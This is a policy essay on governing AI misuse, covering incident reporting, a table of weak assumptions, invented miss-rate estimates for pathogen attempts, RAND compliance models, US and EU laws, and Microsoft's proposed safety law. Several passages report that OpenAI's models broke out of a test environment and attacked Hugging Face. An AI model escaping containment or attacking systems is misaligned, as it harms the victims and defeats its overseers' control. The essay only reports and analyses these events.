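Governments could narrow the gaps without a treaty. Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force, through which countries agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. A similar body could set minimum customer checks for cloud providers. Countries that import chips would strongly resist more forceful schemes, such as letting chip-producing states switch off chips remotely.

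China's participation matters most. American and Chinese experts have met in an unofficial dialogue since October 2019, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects their essays on whether the two governments could cooperate against misuse by non-state groups. An agreement to test whether open-weight models can help with dangerous pathogens before they are published looks more achievable than one on hacking, because a pandemic would hurt both countries, while both governments' intelligence services practise hacking. Until the two governments reach an agreement, the fallback is domestic measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening and stronger login checks.

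### Reporting, and acting on reports

Shared warnings are useful only if firms tell others what they see. Some firms do so voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, passes intelligence to authorities and other companies. But Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, so a firm could often stay silent when disclosure would embarrass it.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a package needs reports from victims as well as developers. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. The order of the announcements doesn't show when OpenAI first knew. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating how the models had broken out of a test environment.

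A report also achieves little unless someone can act on it. According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the FBI declined to comment while others asked for more transparency, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was doing anything.

The dates are clearer for distillation. Developers disclosed the copying in February 2026 and the White House memo followed in April, but NSA's *News & Highlights* dates the joint advisory to 8 September, 138 days after the memo. That is nearly as long as the 143 days between Mythos Preview and an open-weight rival. The government moved much faster in June, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but that order also cut off American defenders. There is little evidence that governments can act both quickly and carefully. Firms therefore need some responses that they have agreed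 with the government beforehand and can start themselves.

### Warning signs and fallbacks

The third column is a judgement from the evidence of 2025 and 2026.

| Assumption | What fails without it | How well it holds | Warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find dangerous abilities first | Staged release; tiered access | Fairly well for complete attacks | Outsiders show an ability the tests missed | Restrict whatever tests can't rule out; keep the power to tighten later |
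| Dangerous ability needs much compute | Training thresholds; checks on large cloud customers | Only for new frontier abilities | A model below the threshold matches one above it | Base duties on tested abilities |
| The model is the right thing to regulate | One-off tests before release | Less each year | A new scaffold sharply raises an old model's scores | Test again; add duties for makers of powerful products |
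| Checks find the real customer | Tiered access; cloud KYC | Poorly against resale and stolen keys | Test purchases lead to verified accounts | Monitor behaviour; use short-lived keys |
| Weights are not stolen | Every safeguard on a hosted model | Unknown | Unexplained large transfers; an unfamiliar service gives the model's distinctive answers | Treat the model as published; help defenders at once |
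| Foreign firms offer no easy substitute | National limits on models and cloud services | For months at most | Blocked methods reappear on foreign models | DNA screening and target defences; common minimum rules |
| Firms report what they see | Shared warnings | Partly | Victims or journalists disclose first | Reports from victims; test orders; outside investigators |
| Governments can act on reports | Official bans and warnings | Slowly, or bluntly | Action takes longer than the lead time | Responses agreed in advance that firms can start |

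### When two assumptions fail together

The joint estimate used invented miss rates for a small group that wants to make a pathogen. In that example, 40% of attempts used an open-weight model, 5% used a stolen identity that beat every barrier, and 9.4% of all attempts got through. Suppose the miss rates stay the same, but a foreign developer publishes a model good enough for every such group to prefer it. Criminals also start selling scientists' accounts, so that a quarter of attempts use a stolen identity.

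| What has failed | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9.4% |
| Every group uses the foreign model | 14.5% |
| A quarter of attempts use stolen identities | 28.5% |
| Both | 32.5% |

If both failures occur, the model developer's refusals and monitoring stop nobody. Chip limits never applied to this group. Only the DNA supplier still blocks attempts. It stops two in three, though the groups it stops may try again. Outbreak detection and vaccines could still limit the harm if someone released a pathogen.

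The supplier also has a cheap fallback. For any order that matches a dangerous sequence, it could call the laboratory's safety officer on a number it finds independently, and ship only to the laboratory's registered address. A thief with a virologist's password would fail this check unless someone inside the laboratory helped. If the check stopped four in five of the stolen-identity orders, the share getting through would fall to 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%, which is lower than when only the foreign model was a problem.

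The fallback works so well because every attempt in the example has to pass the supplier, whichever model the group used. Adding a second filter to the hosted model would have changed nothing. A designer can repeat this exercise for each pair of assumptions and spend any spare money first on the barrier that most often still works when both fail. The exercise would show much weaker protection against groups that already have a live pathogen.

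### Whether leaky restrictions are worth having

Some people conclude from failures like these that restriction is pointless. Toner says many supporters of open-source AI hold this view, arguing that stopping the spread of dangerous models would take draconian measures and still wouldn't work. Toner agrees that this is true of a permanent ban, and compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building a bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but would eventually have to monitor anyone whose soil contained enough uranium.

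Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it. A government that kept trying would need to control open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They note that the United States once restricted encryption software for fear of criminals but later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

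Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the effort on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders gained from them because they could test their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. They don't reject every delay, though. They think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they favour better DNA screening.

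Toner builds a strategy around that time, calling the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread or by forecasting the capability sooner. If a capability reaches open-weight models five months after it first appears, and developers forecast it four months before it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare instead of five. Toner admits that the strategy could still fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once.

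The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and differ mainly on whether anyone will use the delay. So far, Mozilla has used its early access well, but many other open-source maintainers have not been able to keep up with the flaws reported to them.

Partial coverage is easier to defend than delay because its benefit doesn't depend on what others do with the time gained. A DNA supplier that refuses an amateur's order has prevented something, even if a state laboratory could have made the same gene.

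Resilience, the alternative to restriction, also rests on a weak assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs lawmakers, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, and that the US government is bad at this. Like restriction, it depends on governments acting on what they know, which is one of the least certain assumptions in the table. It makes sense to keep restrictions that give defenders time to prepare, tie each one to a named and funded defence, and drop it when that defence is ready or the ability has spread.

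## Assigning duties and enforcing them

If a restriction is meant to end once a defence is ready, someone needs the authority to decide when the defence is ready and to lift the restriction. Other measures also need someone responsible for enforcing them. For example, a DNA supplier may know how to screen an order but skip the check because nobody inspects its work.

The most recent US agreement leaves most of these choices to the companies. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the standards "morally binding" (AsiaOne, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026) and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,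 back data centre expansion*, 2026). A firm that breaks its promises currently risks embarrassment but no fine, though the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

### RAND's four compliance models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), covers seven US regimes that get firms to adopt security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It describes four governance models for frontier AI developers. Its ratings are the researchers' judgements.

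| Model | What makes firms comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law; inspections, penalties and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Only authorised developers can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium certifies members and can publicly expel them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
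| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure; the government offers intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues don't say which regulatory approach is best. They think strict government-led rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter approaches if the risk is smaller.

For years, an industry group called NERC ran a voluntary regime to keep the US electricity grid reliable and secure, but some companies didn't fully follow its standards. NERC itself asked for stronger legal powers, and a 2005 law let it penalise companies that ignored the rules. The September accord most resembles the fourth model, so it has the same weakness that NERC's regime had before 2005.

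Different firms in a package can come under different models. The US policy on DNA screening works much like the second model, because researchers with federal money must buy from certified suppliers. It also has that model's main gap, since buyers without federal money can use uncertified suppliers. A similar condition on cloud companies would reach Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell to the government, but not a small foreign provider that a criminal might choose for that reason. For the group seeking a pathogen, one unscreened supplier may be enough, so only the first model is strong enough for DNA. Industry certification may be adequate for app stores, where a failure does less damage and the store can correct it.

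### Who sets the rules, checks them and pays

A rule can specify exactly what a firm must do, or only the required result, leaving the firm to decide how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues give the example of securing a site that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule that requires a fence makes sense for a factory but not for one laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building works better.

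DNA suppliers all do similar work, so a regulator can set them a detailed rule, such as screening every order above a certain length with approved software. AI developers' safeguards change too quickly for a rule that detailed. A regulator could instead require developers to ensure that a skilled team with $10,000 and a month cannot get a hosted model to carry out a complete network attack. Such a rule needs inspectors who can judge the test, and it gives firms more room to argue that they have done enough.

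Someone also has to keep thresholds current. Reviewers found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical sites in more than ten years. AI thresholds go out of date much faster, so legislators should state the harm in the law and let an agency revise the technical trigger at least once a year.

Outside auditors can fail too. Merchants that take card payments must meet an industry security standard, but some of the scanning tools used to check them missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays them. The regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the developer.

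Regulators need enough staff. The office that enforces HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60, while data breaches rose. The federal programme that authorises cloud services was so slow that some agencies used unauthorised services. Slow vetting of security researchers could similarly push honest users towards open-weight models.

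Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, is preparing an AI safety bill and thinks federal AI rules should work like HIPAA. If Congress follows that model, it would do well to provide more enforcement staff than HIPAA has.

Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, and large AI developers and cloud companies could fund their own oversight in the same way. Public money is a better source of funding for small DNA suppliers and volunteer software maintainers, because they bear the cost of measures that mostly protect other people, and a fee could drive them out.

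### Who may halt a release

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to act quickly on Anthropic's Fable 5. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks the government was right to act but says it had "only one regulatory tool" (The Next Web, 2026). According to legal experts, export controls were never designed for widely available models that customers reach over the internet, so the order might not have survived a court challenge (Fortune, 2026).

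A law that lets an agency halt a release should state what evidence the agency needs, how long an order lasts and how a developer can appeal. For instance, the agency could halt a release for 14 days on its own authority but need a judge's approval to extend the halt. The order should also let vetted defenders keep their access, which the June order did not.

Officials' power to issue orders matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights. They can order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time, but an order issued even a day after the weights are published can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

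### Four packages compared

Three earlier US packages tried to divide duties among several kinds of firm. None is in force. Microsoft's plan is the newest proposal.

| Package | Firms covered | Harms targeted | Triggers | Powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers, owners of large computing clusters, cloud companies, DNA suppliers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | Compulsory reports; conditions on research funding | Revoked in January 2025 |
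| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers, operators of computing clusters | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plans, audits, shutdown capability, lawsuits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Chip exporters, data centres abroad, developers of closed models | Military use and weapons development by rival states | Chip volumes by country; closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Export licences and national caps | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
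| Microsoft's plan (December 2026) | Developers, cloud companies, application firms, users of AI agents, DNA suppliers | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | "True frontier" models; frontier-scale compute; access to high-risk capabilities | Mandatory testing; power to delay or halt releases | Proposal to Congress |

President Biden's order covered the widest range of firms of the three. It set a lower threshold for biological models because these can be dangerous without much compute. But it mainly required companies to report their activities, and gave no one a clear power to stop them. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies verify foreign customers. The department proposed these in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

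No single measure replaced it. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing for the strongest models, the November 2026 policy took over DNA screening for federally funded research, and the remote-access rule covers some Chinese cloud customers. No general US duty to verify cloud customers has taken effect.

SB 1047 had the most precise duties for compute providers. Before a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a computing cluster had to identify the customer, its means of payment and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

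These duties applied only to clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at full speed. A criminal renting eight H100s would have been far below that threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing the bill, which was that it covered models based on their size and cost, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers but dropped the duties on clusters.

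The Diffusion Rule limited most countries to 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, while 18 close allies faced few limits. It put no controls on published open-weight models. Two days before most of the rule's duties were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it went back to country-by-country decisions. The remote-access rule of November 2026 revived one part of the Diffusion Rule's approach, control over who uses chips abroad.

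Two of these packages ended when a new president took office, because they relied on executive action. Firms are unlikely to spend heavily to meet duties that may last only until the next election, which is a good argument for putting the main ones in law.

### Microsoft's plan in detail

Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. It argues in its white paper that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone", because each kind of firm sees different risks and controls different safeguards.

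Microsoft proposes that developers test their own models, qualified outsiders check them, and the government tests for the gravest risks. Models at the "true frontier" would have to undergo government tests before release. Officials have sensitive data that companies lack, such as classified information about weapons. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that the government could delay or halt a model until it met safety requirements, but that Microsoft has not named the agency responsible. Smith compares the agency's role to the FDA's.

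**Legal limits.** *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Smith would bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. The white paper's summary more cautiously calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about which capabilities to prohibit. It proposes government powers that could escalate from requests for information and more testing to limits on compute. The second ban mainly addresses loss of control, and neither ban would do much to stop the group seeking a pathogen.

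**Customer checks.** Microsoft wants know-your-customer checks on customers who seek frontier-scale compute or high-risk capabilities. It also wants every AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task needs. The ShinyHunters affiliates could have done little with a key stolen from an agent that only had permission to read invoices.

To prepare society before a capability spreads, governments and companies would repair software, strengthen critical infrastructure and give defenders AI tools. The plan also calls for stronger screening of customers who order DNA and of the sequences they order.

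**Incident response.** Microsoft distinguishes between compulsory reporting of critical incidents, joint work to contain an attack, and protected sharing of near misses. It also proposes exercises, recovery plans and a review after each serious incident.

Countries would agree on test methods and evaluators' qualifications so that each could accept the others' test results. They would also set common minimum customer checks, use the same fields in incident reports and each name an emergency contact.

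The plan matches the evidence on misuse better than the three earlier packages because it combines access controls with defences that still work when those controls fail. Its largest gap is open-weight models.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from mandatory testing to spare smaller developers from rules they can't meet. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the White House's voluntary testing framework also exempts open models from US companies.

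There is a reasonable case for this while open-weight models trail the frontier. If the government tests a hosted model in January, it learns roughly what open-weight models may be able to do by the summer. An American testing law would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that publishes weights from China.

But some developers of open-weight models are large companies, such as Nvidia, that can certainly afford a test. A mistake with open weights is also permanent, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for hosted ones. A better exemption would cover any model, open or hosted, that adds little to what people can already download. Small developers would then rarely need a government test, and large ones could not avoid it by publishing their weights.

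Microsoft has taken a public position on this issue before, by hosting a July 2026 letter against early limits on open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The letter appeared while the Trump administration was considering how to respond to accusations that Chinese laboratories had copied American models (Loupia, *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

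### Microsoft's interests and its critics

The exemption suits Microsoft's business, whatever its other merits. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it gains when customers run open-weight models on its machines and loses if rules keep those models off the market. It told the Senate Commerce Committee that it was spending more than $80 billion in one fiscal year on data centres and other infrastructure.

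Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The second accusation is weak when applied to the testing rules, because they exempt smaller developers. It is stronger when applied to the customer checks, which small cloud companies would find harder to afford than large ones would.

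Microsoft has wanted rules of this kind for years. Smith (2023) asked the Senate for "safety brakes" on AI in critical infrastructure and for duties on companies to know their customers. Fortune (2023) reported that in May of that year Microsoft had also said that powerful models and the data centres behind them should need licences. This consistency suggests that the plan isn't just a reaction to this year's incidents, though it could also reflect a lasting commercial interest. Microsoft's five steps in 2026 do not include licences for data centres, which would have bound the company directly.

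Other developers disagree about how far the government should go. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants compulsory waiting periods before some releases and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". OpenAI is more cautious about letting the government block models. On-site evaluators would help with harm that models cause before release, which pre-release testing misses. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while one of them was still unreleased.

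### What state and EU law requires

Developers already have binding duties in several places. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newest state laws.

| Law | In force | Main firms covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
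| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's; independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where there is systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |

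The EU's maximum penalties are much larger than California's or New York's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's for a single violation. Published frameworks may still matter in the American states, because regulators and customers can cite a company's own written promise if the company breaks it.

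All four laws put their main duties on model developers. A cloud company has these duties only if it also develops a model the laws cover. The duties don't apply to chip sellers, DNA suppliers, resellers, app stores, payment firms, or most makers of biological design tools, whose models need far less compute. Export controls and the DNA purchasing policy fill part of this gap in the United States, and the proposed Biotech Act would cover DNA suppliers in the EU.

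Legislators have been strictest with the firms that a group seeking a pathogen can most easily avoid, which is nearly the opposite of what would work best against such a group. In the worked example, DNA screening stopped far more attempts than the developer's refusals did.

### Sharing warnings within the law

The incident reports these laws require arrive too late to stop most attacks. Intruders took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while New York gives firms 72 hours to report. Many cases would not qualify. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, such as those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the theft of data from 200 companies would probably not count. Compulsory reports help regulators learn from disasters, but firms need a faster channel for attacks in progress.

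Microsoft's three categories are a sensible way to organise this:

- A developer that loses its model's weights files a compulsory report with the regulator.
- A developer that sees a stolen key in use contacts the key's owner and the cloud company within minutes, without waiting to complete a form.
- A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order files a near-miss report, which the law protects from use against the supplier.

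CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could pass warnings among its members and act as a contact for security agencies. A more ambitious option is an information-sharing centre for AI, like those that banks and power companies have. CSET proposes that CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the most sensitive reports and pass each to an agency that can act on it. It also proposes a secure line for employees whose company breaks its stated commitments. Any such centre should also admit cloud companies and DNA suppliers, because developers alone can't tell whether a user they banned has just ordered a gene.

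Privacy law limits what firms can put in a warning. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the companies it covers disclose customers' messages only in some cases, including emergencies that threaten someone's life. In the EU, a firm needs a legal basis to share personal data and must share no more than the purpose requires. Most warnings can leave out the messages, which only the police would need. A useful warning might contain the IP address an attacker connected from, a coded fingerprint of the payment card, the method of attack and the sender's confidence.

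Banks have clearer protection, because Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial firms that register with the Treasury tell one another about suspected money laundering without being sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives similar protection to firms that share technical signs of cyberattacks, and exempts them from antitrust law, provided that they remove unrelated personal details. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so firms should check that it is in force before relying on it. Because it was written for computer security, it may not protect a firm that warns others that someone has tried to buy dangerous DNA. Congress should extend the same protection to warnings about biological threats.

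Competition law is mostly a problem when firms do more than exchange facts. Three developers face fairly little legal risk if they tell one another that an account belongs to a hacker and each decides for itself what to do, but a court could treat an agreement among them not to serve a certain reseller as a boycott. Firms should therefore avoid sharing prices, sales plans and full customer lists, and record their own reason for each ban.

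Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly flags a biologist, that person could lose access to every model and DNA supplier within a day. Each warning should expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days, unless someone confirms it. The person affected should have a way to correct it.

### A checklist for judging a package

A reader can put these questions to any proposal, including Microsoft's.

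1. Which harm, attacker and scale is it meant to counter? "AI misuse" is not an answer.
2. At each step towards that harm, which firm has a duty to act? A package against pandemics that omits DNA suppliers has missed the main one.
3. What still works if the attacker uses an open-weight model on a private machine?
4. Which single failure, such as a stolen identity, would defeat several measures at once?
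5. Does each trigger track a dangerous ability, or only size and cost? Who updates it, and how often?
6. Who checks compliance, who chooses and pays the checker, and how many staff does the regulator have?
7. Who can halt a release, on what evidence, for how long, and with what appeal?
8. Is the largest penalty big enough to matter to the largest firm?
9. Who receives a warning, and can that person act before the attack is over?
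10. How many honest users will the measures stop or delay, and which of them are defenders?
11. Who gains commercially from the rules and from each exemption?
12. Which duties would survive a change of government?
13. What result would lead the designers to tighten, replace or drop each measure, and on what date will they look?
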